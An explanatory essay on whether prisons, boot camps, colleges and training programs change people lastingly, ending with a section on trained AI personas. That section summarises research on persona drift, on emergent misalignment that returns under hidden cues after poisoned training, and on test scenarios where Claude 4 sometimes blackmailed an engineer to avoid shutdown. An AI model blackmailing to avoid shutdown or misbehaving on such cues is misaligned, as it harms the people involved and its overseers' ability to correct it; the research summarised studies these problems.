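Goffman doubted that total institutions changed people as deeply as intended. In *Asylums* he suggests that former inmates soon forget much of what life inside was like and take ordinary freedoms for granted again, and that their bitterness fades. He thought some people did change permanently, but often not in the way the staff had wanted.

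The change in how outsiders see former inmates does last. Graduates of an officers' school can mention it proudly for the rest of their lives, while former prisoners and mental patients may have to hide where they have been. Goffman adds that inmates often leave just when they have learned to live comfortably inside, so they go from high standing in the institution to low standing outside it. This drop would likely be especially noticeable to a senior resident of a therapeutic community, who has spent a year earning the right to correct other people.

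*Grice and Goffman on irrationality* (The Grice Club, 2015) quotes a passage from Goffman's later book *Stigma*, in which he reports that patients leaving a Washington mental hospital often planned to "pass," or hide their past to some degree. Passing could help or hurt a new identity. Coworkers who don't know about a man's heroin habit will treat him as an ordinary coworker, which is what he is trying to become. But they can't encourage him to stay off heroin, and if he starts to struggle, he can't tell them why.

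### Bennington College

During the Depression of the 1930s, the psychologist Theodore Newcomb studied young women who moved from conservative homes to a liberal community at Bennington, the small, new women's college in rural Vermont where he taught. Most of the students came from rich Republican families, and most of the faculty were liberal. Newcomb measured the students' political views repeatedly as they went through college and published the results in *Personality and Social Change* (1943). In a mock vote during the 1936 presidential election, 62 percent of freshmen chose the Republican, Alf Landon, compared with 15 percent of juniors and seniors.

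Students at Bennington moved left steadily over their four years. According to Converse's memoir of his colleague, *Theodore Mead Newcomb*, the change was greatest among those who were most involved in college life and most respected by their peers. Liberal views were associated with having friends and standing, much as sobriety was at Synanon. According to seminar notes headed *McAdam, Doug. (1989) The Biographical Consequences of Activism* (2008), Newcomb did not think conservative students dropping out explained the change, though it might have accounted for some of the difference between class years.

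Newcomb went back to the same women around 1960, when they were middle-aged. In *Persistence and Regression of Changed Attitudes* (1963), he compared the views of 130 of them on leaving college with their choice between Richard Nixon and John F. Kennedy:

| Views on leaving college | Preferred Nixon | Preferred Kennedy |
|---|---|---|
| Most liberal quarter | 3 | 30 |
| Second quarter | 8 | 25 |
| Third quarter | 18 | 13 |
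| Most conservative quarter | 22 | 11 |

Converse reports that women who had become liberal at college were as stable in their views as those who had arrived liberal. This suggests that the college produced more than surface conformity, since women who had only conformed should have moved away from liberal views more than the others.

Near the end of his life, Newcomb began a third round with a colleague, Duane Alwin, about fifty years after the first. They expected to reach about 400 of the women, according to the grant abstract on Grantome. *Political Attitudes over the Life Span* (Alwin, Cohen and Newcomb, 1991) reports on the 335 they interviewed in 1984. Nearly three-quarters of them preferred the Democrat, Walter Mondale, to Ronald Reagan that year, compared with about a quarter of women of similar age and education.

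Newcomb thought the women's later companions explained much of this stability. Those who had stayed liberal mostly had liberal husbands and friends, while those who had moved back to the right tended to have conservative husbands. Berger and Luckmann would have predicted this, but the women also chose their husbands. Alford and colleagues (2011) studied thousands of American couples and found that spouses are politically alike partly because of whom they choose to marry, not because of persuasion afterwards. A woman with firm liberal views would probably have looked for a husband who shared them, and might have stayed liberal without him.

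Both explanations can be true. A student who left Bennington as a convinced liberal could choose a liberal husband because of her views, and he could then make it easier for her to keep them. But she had much more choice about whom she lived with than a man who leaves prison with no money and whose only offer of a bed comes from his cousin.

Political views are also fairly stable in adults who never experienced anything like Bennington. The seminar notes describe a study by Sears and Funk that followed 1,272 people from about age 30 to retirement. Their party loyalty and ideology in 1940 correlated at about 0.65 with their views 37 years later, where 1 would mean that everyone had kept the same place relative to the others. Sears points out that an attitude can last because it is strong or because nothing has challenged it. The Bennington women who married liberals may never have had to defend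 their views at home.

### Freedom Summer

Doug McAdam's study of civil rights volunteers, which the same notes summarize, has a better comparison group. In the summer of 1964, student volunteers went to Mississippi to register Black voters and teach, at some risk to their lives. McAdam traced 212 applicants who went and 118 who didn't. The two groups' application forms had looked much alike.

The students who volunteered in Mississippi were more politically active than the no-shows afterwards, and still were many years later. They also had lower incomes and more divorces, so the lasting differences went beyond their opinions. The most active volunteers were those who had kept in touch with others from that summer, as the sociological account predicts. But the students weren't randomly assigned to go to Mississippi or to stay in touch, so there are other possible explanations. Some of the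 no-shows may have stayed home because they were less committed, and people who stay in politics will also keep running into old comrades.

### When the storm kept parolees away

Hurricane Katrina, which struck New Orleans in August 2005, came closer to random assignment. It destroyed or damaged much of the housing that men leaving prison would have gone back to. Kirk used the storm in *A Natural Experiment on Residential Change and Recidivism* (2009) to test whether living somewhere else reduced their chances of returning to prison.

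He compared men from the New Orleans area who left prison before the storm with similar men who left after it. Comparing men who moved with men who went home could have been misleading, because the movers might have been more determined to change. Many more of the men released after the storm settled in a different parish, Louisiana's equivalent of a county. If the storm affected their return to prison only by making them move, any difference in how often the two groups returned must come from the additional men who moved.

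Like Bloom's correction for people who refuse treatment, this method divides the difference in reimprisonment by the extra share of men who moved. Kirk estimated that moving lowered the chance of reimprisonment in the first year by about 15 percentage points.

Moving to a new parish seems to have done more than briefly delay a return to prison. In *Residential change as a turning point in the life course of crime* (2012), Kirk followed parolees for three years. Those who had moved were still less likely to have gone back to prison, and their risk never rose above that of the men who had gone home during that time. Three years is longer than many boot camp studies lasted, but too short to show a permanent change.

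The weak point is the assumption that the storm affected parolees' return to prison only by making them move. Katrina also disrupted police, courts and parole offices, scattered the parolees' friends and relatives, and changed the local job market. A man could have stayed out of prison in late 2005 because the police had no time to arrest him. Kirk tried to adjust for such changes, but he may have missed some. The result also comes from men who moved because of the storm, and they may differ from men who would move for a subsidy.

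If the effect is real, identity is only one possible reason for it. A man in a new parish has fewer chances to meet his old partners in crime, doesn't know where to buy drugs, sees fewer cues for his old habits, and isn't known to the police. None of that requires him to think of himself differently. Kirk's study of the storm mostly tested what happens when men are separated from their old companions, since he did not place them in a church or therapeutic community that would treat them as new people.

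Kirk got the idea partly from interviews in *Shared Beginnings, Divergent Lives* (2003) with men who had left crime years before. In a talk for the National Institute of Justice, he said some of them had stressed the importance of getting away from their old neighborhoods and their contacts there. He later asked whether it matters how many other parolees live nearby. The Society Pages explains that Katrina spread released prisoners across the region instead of clustering them in a few neighborhoods. Kirk compared neighborhoods whose share of parolees had changed a lot with neighborhoods where it hadn't, and found that concentrating parolees raised the rate of return to prison.

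The obvious policy is to help people move, and the Office of Justice Programs' *Going home or not* mentions changing the rules on where parolees may live and giving them housing vouchers. *The impact of residential change and housing stability on recidivism* (2018) describes a Maryland pilot of housing assistance by Kirk and colleagues. They offered people leaving prison free housing away from their home area and randomly assigned others to a comparison group. The pilot had too few participants to settle whether moving itself reduces crime. Moving also has drawbacks that a hurricane study can easily miss, since a cousin who is a bad influence may also be the only person willing to offer a place to stay.

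### What employers do with a record

A man who moves away from his old neighbors still has his criminal record. The sociologist Devah Pager tested how much a record matters to employers in *The Mark of a Criminal Record* (2003). She hired four male college students in Milwaukee, two white and two Black, and sent them in same-race pairs to apply for entry-level jobs. One man in each pair said he had served 18 months in prison for a drug felony. The men in each pair swapped roles regularly so that differences in charm or looks would even out. The white pair applied to 150 employers and the Black pair to 200.

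| Applicants | Called back with no record | Called back with a record |
|---|---|---|
| White | 34% | 17% |
| Black | 14% | 5% |

A criminal record cut white applicants' callbacks in half and Black applicants' by almost two-thirds. White men who said they had been to prison were called back slightly more often than Black men who said they hadn't.

None of the students in Pager's experiment had been to prison, so the employers were reacting to the label rather than to any effect of prison on the men. Someone who has changed completely faces the same reaction, because an employer reading his application can't tell him from someone who hasn't. The experiment doesn't show how many of the rejected applicants would have found work elsewhere, or whether rejection leads people back to crime. But it does show a problem that most programs leave to their graduates, many of whom already had convictions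 when they arrived.

Some American states and cities responded by banning questions about convictions on job application forms, which makes it easier to "pass" in Goffman's sense, at least until the interview. Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, sent about 15,000 fictitious applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after such laws took effect. When employers asked about records, applicants without one got about 63 percent more callbacks. After employers stopped asking, white applicants' advantage over Black applicants in callbacks grew from 7 percent to 43 percent. Employers who couldn't see whether applicants had a record apparently used race to guess, so the laws helped some people with convictions at the expense of Black applicants without them.

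### Other residents as bad company

In Berger and Luckmann's theory, a new identity depends on other people confirming it. In a residential program, those people are mostly other residents, who may prefer the old identity. In a boot camp, for example, dozens of young offenders share one barracks and may listen to each other instead of the drill instructor.

Dishion, McCord and Poulin (1999), in *When Interventions Harm*, reported two experiments in which bringing troubled boys or teenagers together seemed to make them worse. In the first, researchers randomly assigned 119 high-risk young adolescents to different combinations of group sessions for teenagers and classes for parents, or to neither. Those who attended the teenage groups smoked more, and their teachers reported more delinquency, even three years later. Dishion's recordings of boys talking with their friends suggested a reason,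 since boys who got a laugh when they talked about breaking rules tended to get into more trouble later.

The second experiment, the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, began in Massachusetts in 1939. Researchers matched boys in pairs and tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair would get years of help from a counselor. Three decades later the boys who got help had turned out worse on average, with more crime, early deaths and serious alcohol or mental problems. The harm was concentrated among boys the program had sent to summer camp more than once. The coin toss provides convincing evidence that the program caused the overall harm, but the boys who went back to camp weren't chosen at random. If counselors sent the boys they were most worried about, those boys might have done badly anyway.

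Weiss and colleagues (2005), however, combined results from many treatment studies in *Iatrogenic Effects of Group Treatment for Antisocial Youths* and found little support for the idea that group treatment usually makes antisocial youths worse. This fits the boot camp average, which shows no general increase in reoffending. Programs could still have harmed some residents if their other parts offset that harm in the average.

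The most useful evidence comes from *Building Criminal Capital behind Bars* (Bayer, Hjalmarsson and Pozen, 2009), a study of more than 8,000 young people in 169 juvenile facilities in Florida. It compared youths who had been in the same facility at slightly different times, and so with different people. Youths with a record of a particular crime, such as burglary or a drug offense, were more likely to commit it again if more of the others had the same record. Youths with no history of the crime generally did not pick it up. This suggests that bad company in an institution mainly strengthens what a resident already does. That is a serious problem for programs that admit people because they share a habit, though a therapeutic community tries to make its residents disapprove of the habit together.

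### A new account of oneself

Some criminologists think this emphasis on surroundings portrays people as too passive. Two men can return to the same street with the same record, and only one stops offending. In *Making Good* (2001), Shadd Maruna looks for the difference in how such people explain their lives. He interviewed people in Liverpool with long criminal histories and compared 30 who had stopped offending with 20 who hadn't.

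The persistent offenders in Maruna's study mostly described themselves as doomed and said they had little control over their lives. Those who had stopped told what he calls a redemption script. They said they had always been decent underneath, that bad circumstances had led them into crime, that someone had believed in them, and that they now wanted to use their experience to help others. This isn't an especially accurate account of a long criminal past, and Maruna doesn't claim it is. He thinks it helps because it lets people give up crime without having to become someone else.

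Boot camps tell newcomers that their old selves are worthless and have to go, which is nearly the opposite of Maruna's theory. If Maruna is right, a better program would help them find something in their past worth keeping. The few former prisoners of the Chinese who kept their new outlook had similarly joined it to a conscience they already had.

Giordano, Cernkovich and Rudolph (2002) give surroundings a larger role in *Gender, Crime, and Desistance*. They followed up girls and boys who had been in Ohio juvenile institutions in 1982 and interviewed 210 of them as adults in 1995. In their account, a person first becomes open to change, then meets a "hook for change," such as a job, a partner, a child or a religion, and uses it to build a "replacement self." Eventually crime no longer seems attractive or fitting. A hook has no effect on someone who isn't ready to use it. In their sample,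 neither a close marriage nor a steady job was strongly related to giving up crime, which would be surprising if good company were enough by itself.

Berger and Luckmann give a reason to be careful with these stories. They expected converts to sincerely reinterpret their pasts as leading up to the present. A man who has stayed out of trouble for five years can believe he was always good at heart more easily than a man who was arrested last month. Interviews held after the change can't show whether the story came before it or resulted from it.

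*The 'Chicken and Egg' of Subjective and Social Factors in Desistance from Crime* (LeBel, Burnett and colleagues, 2008) draws on pre-release interviews with 130 men in English prisons, whose outcomes were followed for about ten years. Men who thought of themselves as family men did better, and men who felt stigmatized were more likely to return to prison, even when the researchers accounted for the practical problems the men met outside. Hindsight can't explain the result, because the men described themselves before anyone knew how they would do. But the men who called themselves family men may well have had families who visited them regularly, and that support could also explain why they did better.

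## Which intensive programs have produced lasting change?

Some intensive programs have left people better off years later, mostly in their schooling and work and less clearly in their conduct. The best evidence comes from two American programs for young people, Youth ChalleNGe and Job Corps, because a lottery decided who got in. Both raised qualifications and, for a time, earnings. Over twenty years of follow-up, the earnings gain from Job Corps disappeared for most applicants. Two boot camps, one in Minnesota and one in England, seem to have reduced crime, unlike the average camp, but their participants were not chosen by lottery.

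### Youth ChalleNGe: more diplomas, same arrests

The National Guard, a part-time military reserve, runs Youth ChalleNGe for 16- to 18-year-olds who have dropped out of school or been expelled. Participants live for 22 weeks in barracks, often on a military base, in platoons that staff supervise day and night. They don't have to enlist afterwards. Most study for the GED, a certificate that stands in for a high school diploma. The Wisconsin program that parents reported on favorably is one of the Youth ChalleNGe sites.

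To graduate, a youth needs a job, a place in school or training, or an enlistment lined up. A mentor then keeps in touch at least four times a month for a year. The youths nominate their own mentors, often a relative, a family friend or someone from church. This is a sensible way to deal with the loss of support that follows most residential programs, since the mentor is already part of the life the youth returns to.

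MDRC, a nonprofit research organization, ran the trial at ten sites. Between 2005 and 2007 a lottery gave 2,320 applicants a place and turned away 754. About three years later, 1,173 of them answered a survey. The analysis kept everyone in the group the lottery had put them in, even though, as CrimeSolutions reports, only 53 percent of those offered a place graduated. These results come from an MDRC handout, Brookings' *National Guard Youth ChalleNGe Program* (2012):

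| Three years after the lottery | Offered a place | Turned away |
|---|---|---|
| Has a high school diploma or GED | 72% | 56% |
| Has some college credit | 35% | 19% |
| Working at the time of the survey | 58% | 51% |
| Earnings in the past year | $13,515 | $11,248 |
| Arrested since the lottery | 51% | 51% |
| Convicted since the lottery | 28% | 25% |

Only the first four differences are statistically significant. An earnings gain of 20 percent is large for a five-month program, especially since nearly half of the people in the first column never graduated. If only the graduates benefited, their gain would have been about $4,300 a year.

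The program did no better than no program at reducing crime, and the survey was large enough to rule out a big reduction. The 95 percent intervals run from about six fewer people arrested per hundred to about five more, and from about two fewer convicted to about eight more. MDRC's *Making the Transition* reported that at 21 months, youths admitted to the program had been less likely to be convicted than those who weren't, so there may have been an early benefit that faded. Some early differences in health had already disappeared by 21 months.

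The lead in qualifications shrank too. At nine months, 46 percent of the program group had a diploma or GED, compared with 10 percent of the control group, Youth Today reported. At 21 months the figures were 61 and 36 percent. The gap fell from 36 points to 25 and then to 16. People don't lose diplomas, so the gap narrowed because the control group was catching up, as the people who left Odyssey House early had done. Part of ChalleNGe's effect was to give youths a certificate sooner than they would have got it anyway.

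Participants who were 16 may even have lost more than they gained. The program seems to have reduced the number of them who earned a regular high school diploma, probably because some took the GED, which employers value less, instead of going back to school.

CrimeSolutions rates the program "Ineffective" because, after three years, the program group did not differ from the comparison group in arrests, delinquency, drug use or psychological distress. That label is fair as a judgment of whether barracks life changed how these youths behaved, but it is misleading for a parent who mainly hopes that a child who has left school will find work. The program group was slightly worse off in some ways, since its members were more likely to be overweight and, if sexually active, less likely to use birth control consistently.

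The trial may also overstate how well the typical ChalleNGe site works. MDRC chose programs with stable staff and more applicants than places, and it relied on the youths' own reports of their outcomes. Mentoring was uneven, and some sites had little money to track it. Most of the graduates researchers interviewed found going home hard and had few people to help them, according to Youth Today's *Three-Year Results of the National Guard Youth ChalleNGe Evaluation* (2011).

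### Job Corps over twenty years

Job Corps is a much larger federal program that teaches trades and school subjects to disadvantaged people aged 16 to 24, most of whom live at its centers. It has no military drill. In the mid-1990s a lottery decided which eligible applicants nationwide could enroll, and *Does Job Corps Work?* (Schochet, Burghardt and McConnell, 2008) reports results for about 15,400 of them.

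At first the program did well on almost every measure. Participants stayed eight months on average and got about 1,000 more hours of instruction than they would have otherwise. Their chances of earning a GED and of earning a vocational certificate each rose by more than 20 percentage points. Over four years, their arrest and conviction rates fell by about 15 percent. They also earned more in the third and fourth years after the lottery.

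The reduction in crime is better than anything ChalleNGe achieved, but, like the results for Amity's aftercare, it was measured over a period that includes months participants spent in residence.

Schochet (2018), in *National Job Corps Study*, used tax records to follow 15,127 of the same people up to 2015, when they were between 36 and 44. By then, 64.1 percent of those who had been offered a place had a wage or salaried job, compared with 64.0 percent of those who hadn't. From 2001 to 2015, people in the first group earned an average of $207,708 in such jobs, $286 more than those in the second. The program cost roughly $25,000 a person.

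MDRC's last survey of ChalleNGe came about three years after its lottery, the same point at which Job Corps also seemed to have raised earnings permanently. ChalleNGe's gain may have lasted longer than Job Corps's, but the survey was too early to show whether it did.

Schochet thinks Job Corps did have a lasting benefit for people who were 20 to 24 when they applied. These are his estimates of the effect on those who enrolled:

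| Age at application | Effect on employment in 2013 | In 2014 | In 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 17 | −0.8 points | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| 18 to 19 | −4.6 | −4.6 | −2.3 |
| 20 to 24 | +4.2 | +4.2 | +4.2 |

In the oldest group, 6.6 percent of those offered a place received disability benefits in 2015, compared with 9.0 percent of those not offered one. Participants in this group also earned about $1,265 more that year, though a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

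*Long‐Run Labor Market Effects of the Job Corps Program* (Schochet, 2021), the published article, reports these gains in its abstract. When the article first appeared online, Straight Talk on Evidence (2020), a website that examines claims about social programs, called this selective reporting and warned that officials who read only the abstract would think Job Corps had proven long-term benefits. The criticism seems right about the abstract, but the 2018 report states plainly that there was no lasting effect on earnings or employment overall.

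The employment gain among the oldest applicants is significant only at the 10 percent level, while the loss among 18- and 19-year-olds in 2013 and 2014 is significant at the stricter and more usual 5 percent level. The evidence that Job Corps harmed the 18- and 19-year-olds is therefore at least as strong as the evidence that it helped the oldest applicants. Since it is hard to see why a training program would harm them, the loss is more likely due to chance, which could also explain some of the gain.

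The oldest group had already stood out in the earlier tax data, so Schochet didn't go looking for a favorable subgroup after twenty years. He also points out that the oldest participants earned more than their controls in every year but one from 1998 to 2015. But the yearly results all come from the same people. If the lottery happened to give places to slightly more employable 22-year-olds, they would have earned slightly more every year even without Job Corps. The drop in disability benefits is harder to dismiss, and is probably the trial's best evidence of a lasting effect, because it appeared only from about 2006 and then grew.

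### Minnesota's Challenge Incarceration Program

Minnesota's legislature created a boot camp called the Challenge Incarceration Program in 1992. Prisoners spend about six months in the camp (Phase I), then move to intensive supervision in the community. The camp shortens their time in prison. Under Minnesota Statutes' *Challenge Incarceration Program* (2008), the corrections commissioner selects participants from eligible prisoners, who must agree to take part and sign a contract.

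*Removing a Nail From the Boot Camp Coffin* (Duwe and Kerschner, 2008) retrospectively compared prisoners who had gone through the program with a constructed control group that did not differ significantly from them on recorded traits. Over a long follow-up, participants were less likely to be rearrested, convicted of a new felony or returned to prison for a new crime. They were about as likely as the control group to return to prison overall, perhaps because intensive supervision led to more technical violations.

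The comparison covered everyone who entered the camp, including those who failed it. CrimeSolutions reports that the benefit was significant only among people who completed Phase I, but that pattern could appear even if the camp did nothing, because the people who completed Phase I may have been likely to do better anyway.

Selection may also explain some of the overall result, because the prisoners in the program had volunteered and been picked, while the control group resembled them only in recorded characteristics.

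The savings are more certain than the effect on crime. Duwe and Kerschner estimate that the program saved Minnesota at least $6.2 million, partly because graduates left prison early, which would have saved money even if the camp had changed nobody. Graduates who returned to prison also stayed 40 fewer days than returning prisoners from the control group, because fewer of them had committed a new crime.

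### Ten years after Thorn Cross

Thorn Cross, a young men's prison in the north of England, ran a 25-week program for 18- to 21-year-olds called High Intensity Training. According to CrimeSolutions, their day started at six with cleaning and drill and ended at ten at night, with about an hour and a quarter of free time that they had to earn. They spent most of the day on education, job training, exercise and a course in thinking before acting. In the last phase they went out on work placements.

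*How long did it last?* (Jolliffe, Farrington and Howard, 2013) compared 176 men who entered the program with 127 who went to other prisons and had a similar predicted risk of reconviction. It counted their convictions over ten years, a longer follow-up than in almost any other boot camp study. By the end, men from the program had been reconvicted an average of 15.6 times, and the others 18.7 times.

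The program's advantage weakened after about four years, but the total number of convictions it seemed to have prevented kept rising, from 1.35 per man after two years to 3.35 after ten. That is about 0.68 a year during the first two years and 0.25 a year during the next eight. Some decline was likely even if the program had kept its full effect, because most men commit fewer crimes as they get older, which leaves fewer convictions to prevent.

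How effective the program looks depends heavily on the measure. Most of the men in both groups were convicted again, and CrimeSolutions rates Thorn Cross "Ineffective" too because the share reconvicted within ten years was not significantly different. Jolliffe and colleagues counted how often the men were convicted, and estimate that each pound spent on the program had saved £1.13 after two years and £3.93 after ten. A man with 15 convictions is hardly reformed, but three fewer crimes that end in court mean roughly three fewer victims, and possibly more.

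However, Thorn Cross's selection team interviewed candidates and took those it thought would respond well, while the comparison group included men who had refused to join, behaved badly or seemed unmotivated. Matching the groups on a risk score can't correct for these differences. Researchers also suspected some selection in the other direction, with other prisons hiding their best-behaved inmates from the team so as not to lose them.

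Selection alone could easily explain the result if the selectors had picked men who were keen to change at the time. Such keenness wears off, which would also explain why the advantage shrank. A lottery among the men the team approved would have settled whether selection explained the result.

### What the German army did to agreeableness

Boot camps are modeled on armies, but the effect of ordinary military service on character is hard to measure because people who enlist differ from those who don't. In *Military Training and Personality Trait Development*, Jackson and colleagues (2012) used the German system of the time, in which young men had to serve but could choose civilian work instead of the army. The men had filled in personality questionnaires at school, before either kind of service.

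The men who went on to choose the army were already less agreeable (less warm and cooperative), less open to new experiences and less prone to worry than those who chose civilian service. In a study that began after enlistment, all of these differences would have looked like effects of the army.

Jackson and colleagues then allowed for those earlier differences and found that, after training, the recruits were less agreeable than comparable men who hadn't served in the army. The gap was still there five years later, when the men had gone on to university or jobs. So a closed institution seems able to shift a personality trait for years after people leave it, though not in a direction that a boot camp would promote. The study found no gain in conscientiousness, the trait that drill is most obviously meant to build.

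Part of the gap may have come from changes in the civilian service group. German civilian service often meant caring for elderly or disabled people, and several months of that could make a young man more agreeable. The study compares only these two groups, so it doesn't show how either compares with men who went straight to university.

### Five features the programs share

It is tempting to make a list of whatever these programs have in common and call it a recipe.

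| Program | Voluntary entry | Skills or credentials | Continued support | Changed destination | Length of stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youth ChalleNGe | Yes | GED, sometimes a diploma | A year with a mentor | A job, school place or enlistment, but usually the same hometown | 22 weeks |
| Job Corps | Yes | GED and trade certificates | Help finding work | No | 8 months on average |
| Minnesota | Yes, in return for early release | Some schooling | Intensive supervision | No | About 6 months |
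| Thorn Cross | Yes, and staff chose | National qualifications, job training | Work placement before release | No | 25 weeks |
| German army | Chosen over civilian service | Not the purpose | No | No | About 9 months |

None of these studies tested any of the five features on its own. The two lotteries decided who was offered a whole program, so they can't show which part of it mattered. ChalleNGe, for instance, never assigned mentors to some graduates but not others. After three years, 56 percent of the youths offered a place said they were still in touch with their mentors, but those who kept in touch were probably already doing better.

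Participants entered all of these programs voluntarily, so voluntary entry can't explain the differences between them. But it does limit who the results apply to, because they don't show how Job Corps would work for people ordered to attend. New Zealand's courts can now order people into intensive programs.

*Boot camps*, a summary by the Youth Endowment Fund, a British charity that studies youth violence, comes closer to a test. It draws on a review of 17 studies and, like the Campbell review's findings on juvenile camps, suggests that camps with counseling work better. Education, job training, drug treatment and aftercare made no apparent difference, though 17 studies are too few to rule out an effect from any of them.

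The studies of Amity and Quehanna are better evidence on aftercare, though they are disputed. None of the programs in the table resettled people away from where they had lived, so the parolees who couldn't go home after Hurricane Katrina provide better evidence on the effect of moving somewhere new after release. A camp's distance from home may even be a disadvantage if it cuts residents off from the place they have to return to. The Youth Endowment Fund's technical report lists remote sites and poor aftercare as the main practical problems of the camps it covers.

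Longer stays weren't associated with more lasting gains either. Job Corps kept people longer than ChalleNGe did and cost a great deal, but its overall earnings gain disappeared. Because the two programs took different people in different decades, comparing them is a poor test of the effect of an extra three months.

Both lottery trials found better results among older participants, but they conflict on 18-year-olds, so they don't support a single rule about age. The older group in ChalleNGe was 17 and 18. In Job Corps, 18- and 19-year-olds did worst of all, and the benefits went to people in their early twenties.

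### A diploma or a different person

Besides changing a person, a program can change his position, for example by getting him a diploma. This avoids several of the problems that make new behavior hard to keep up at home. A diploma lasts without reminders or companions, and it is as valuable in his old neighborhood as it was in the barracks.

ChalleNGe seems mostly to have improved the youths' position in education and work. After three years, they had more certificates, more college credit and higher earnings than the youths who had been turned away, but reported about as much delinquency, drug use and distress. If five months of military discipline had given them more self-control, they should have reported less of at least one of these problems.

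The survey may have missed a change in character that showed only at work. An employer may have hired a graduate because of his GED, or kept him on because he had learned to turn up on time. CNA, a research organization that has studied ChalleNGe, suspects that sites' results differ partly because some sites are better at building traits such as the belief that one's own efforts matter. This is still a guess, and CNA recommended that future research look into it.

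Researchers could learn more by comparing ChalleNGe graduates who barely passed the GED with those who barely failed, since both groups would have spent the same time in the program and have nearly the same knowledge. If those who passed went on to earn more, the certificate itself would account for much of the program's effect on earnings. If both groups earned more than similar youths who had never attended, that would suggest the program had taught them something or changed them.

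Job Corps improved its participants' position in the job market, but for most of them the advantage was temporary. They came out with far more certificates than the control group, yet within a few years most of them had no advantage in earnings. Some of the controls will have gained certificates or experience by then, and a GED probably matters less to an employer who can look at ten years of work.

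## Do trained AI personas face the same problem when deployed?

Trained AI personas face the same problem to some extent. A language model can behave well in the kinds of conversation its training covered and pass its developer's tests, yet misbehave in other settings once deployed. But trained character often carries over, especially when the training is varied and explains the reasons for good conduct. Most of the pressures that pull people back into old habits also have no counterpart for a deployed model.

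### From predicting text to playing an assistant

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. A model that can predict what a doctor, a pirate or a con man would say next can also write as any of them. In a second stage, called post-training, developers teach it to write as one stable character, or persona, which is a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. They give it sample conversations to imitate and reward responses that people prefer or that follow written principles.

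Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The weights normally stay fixed after release, but the situations vary far more than they did in training. People may talk to the assistant about a divorce, have it work on software for hours, or use it as an agent that sends emails and runs programs by itself.

Training corresponds to the institution and deployment to life outside, so the question is whether the character a model acquires in training carries over to deployment. Only the model's conduct in the two settings matters here, so answering the question doesn't require deciding whether the model has beliefs or a self.

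### How conversations move the persona

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, recorded the internal activity of three openly available models while each played up to 275 characters, including a consultant and a ghost. The activity varied most with how closely the character resembled the usual assistant. The researchers subtracted the average activity for the other characters from the average for the assistant, and used the result to measure how far a model had moved from its trained persona.

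They then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed close to the assistant persona when discussing coding or writing, but drifted far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. In one of these, a simulated user mentioned that family members were worried, and the model replied, "You're not losing touch with reality."

The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in a model's position on the scale. In another conversation, the user first told a model to play a broker who helped with insider trading, and the model gave out unethical information. After a series of ordinary how-to questions, it moved back toward the assistant persona and refused the next harmful request about half the time. This looks more like stimulus control, as when the rats pressed a lever during a tone,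 than like a habit wearing off.

Models that had moved away from the assistant persona were more likely to answer harmful requests, though the correlation was moderate. Lu and colleagues counteracted this by keeping the internal activity from falling below its typical level on the scale. In two of the models, this cut harmful responses to prompts that impose a bad persona by nearly 60 percent, without lowering scores on tests of ability. But the users in the long conversations were simulated, and none of the three models was among the most advanced.

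In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied real coding sessions, some more than a thousand turns long. They copied a session at several points, asked each copy an unrelated question, such as what its favorite programming language was, then discarded the copy. An assistant usually says in a fresh chat that it has no preferences, but after a long session it might choose Python. The researchers tested 23 models on one session and rated how assistant-like their answers were, from 0 to 3. Seventeen scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after meaningless text of the same length.

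This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that coding keeps models in character, because the two studies measured different things. Lu and colleagues measured internal activity during coding, while Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding with personal questions. Having a favorite programming language is also not misconduct. The size of the effect depended on which AI model did the rating. Across all 57 sessions, the main rater's scores dropped by an average of 0.165 points, other raters' scores did not agree on the direction of the change, and the combined scores of two raters showed no drop.

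The drift that the main rater found was present early in a session and then declined slightly. A reminder of about 60 words largely restored the assistant's manner, though on other formatting tasks an unrelated exchange with the same structure worked just as well.

### Misconduct that returns with old cues

A model trained on a narrow kind of misconduct, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, may start to misbehave on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Adding good examples to the training makes the misalignment disappear from the standard tests, but *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that it can return when a question resembles the bad examples.

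Researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful or hostile answers to general questions. When the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip," 8.7 percent of its answers were harmful or hostile.

They also trained models on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. The table shows how often the models gave harmful or hostile answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, with and without an instruction to format the answer like a piece of code:

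| Model | Insecure code in the training | Plain questions | Same questions in a code format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Someone who tested these models only with plain questions would conclude that even the worst mixture had done little harm.

Dubiński and colleagues ran an experiment in the same order as the animal studies of renewal, in which an old habit returns with the old surroundings. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 10,000 good conversations, and finally tested it with the code format. It misbehaved in 0.41 percent of its answers, compared with none for a model that had never seen the insecure code. The later training therefore removed nearly all of the misconduct, a much better result than the rats' relapse would suggest.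 But a widely used model answers a great many questions, and at that rate a million questions with the right cue would produce about 4,100 bad answers.

Dubiński and colleagues note that MacDiarmid and colleagues reported this kind of misconduct in 2025, in a model that had since been trained further on human preferences. So the problem is not limited to poisoned recipes.

The cue can also be hard to guess. One way to limit the damage from bad training examples is to add an instruction during training that makes the bad behavior look requested, so that the model won't behave that way without it. The researchers tried this with answers that matched facts about Hitler's life, using the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." Most of the resulting models almost never gave their name as Hitler without the instruction but nearly always did with it. Some also did so when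 told never to adopt unexpected characters. The wording had become a cue regardless of its meaning, so testers can't find such cues just by asking which instructions would make misconduct reasonable.

### From chat to tools

Anthropic's harmlessness training did not always carry over to new situations in Claude 4. In tests set in fictional companies, where the model could read emails and take actions, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to the fact that nearly all the examples meant to make Claude harmless were chats in which it had no tools.

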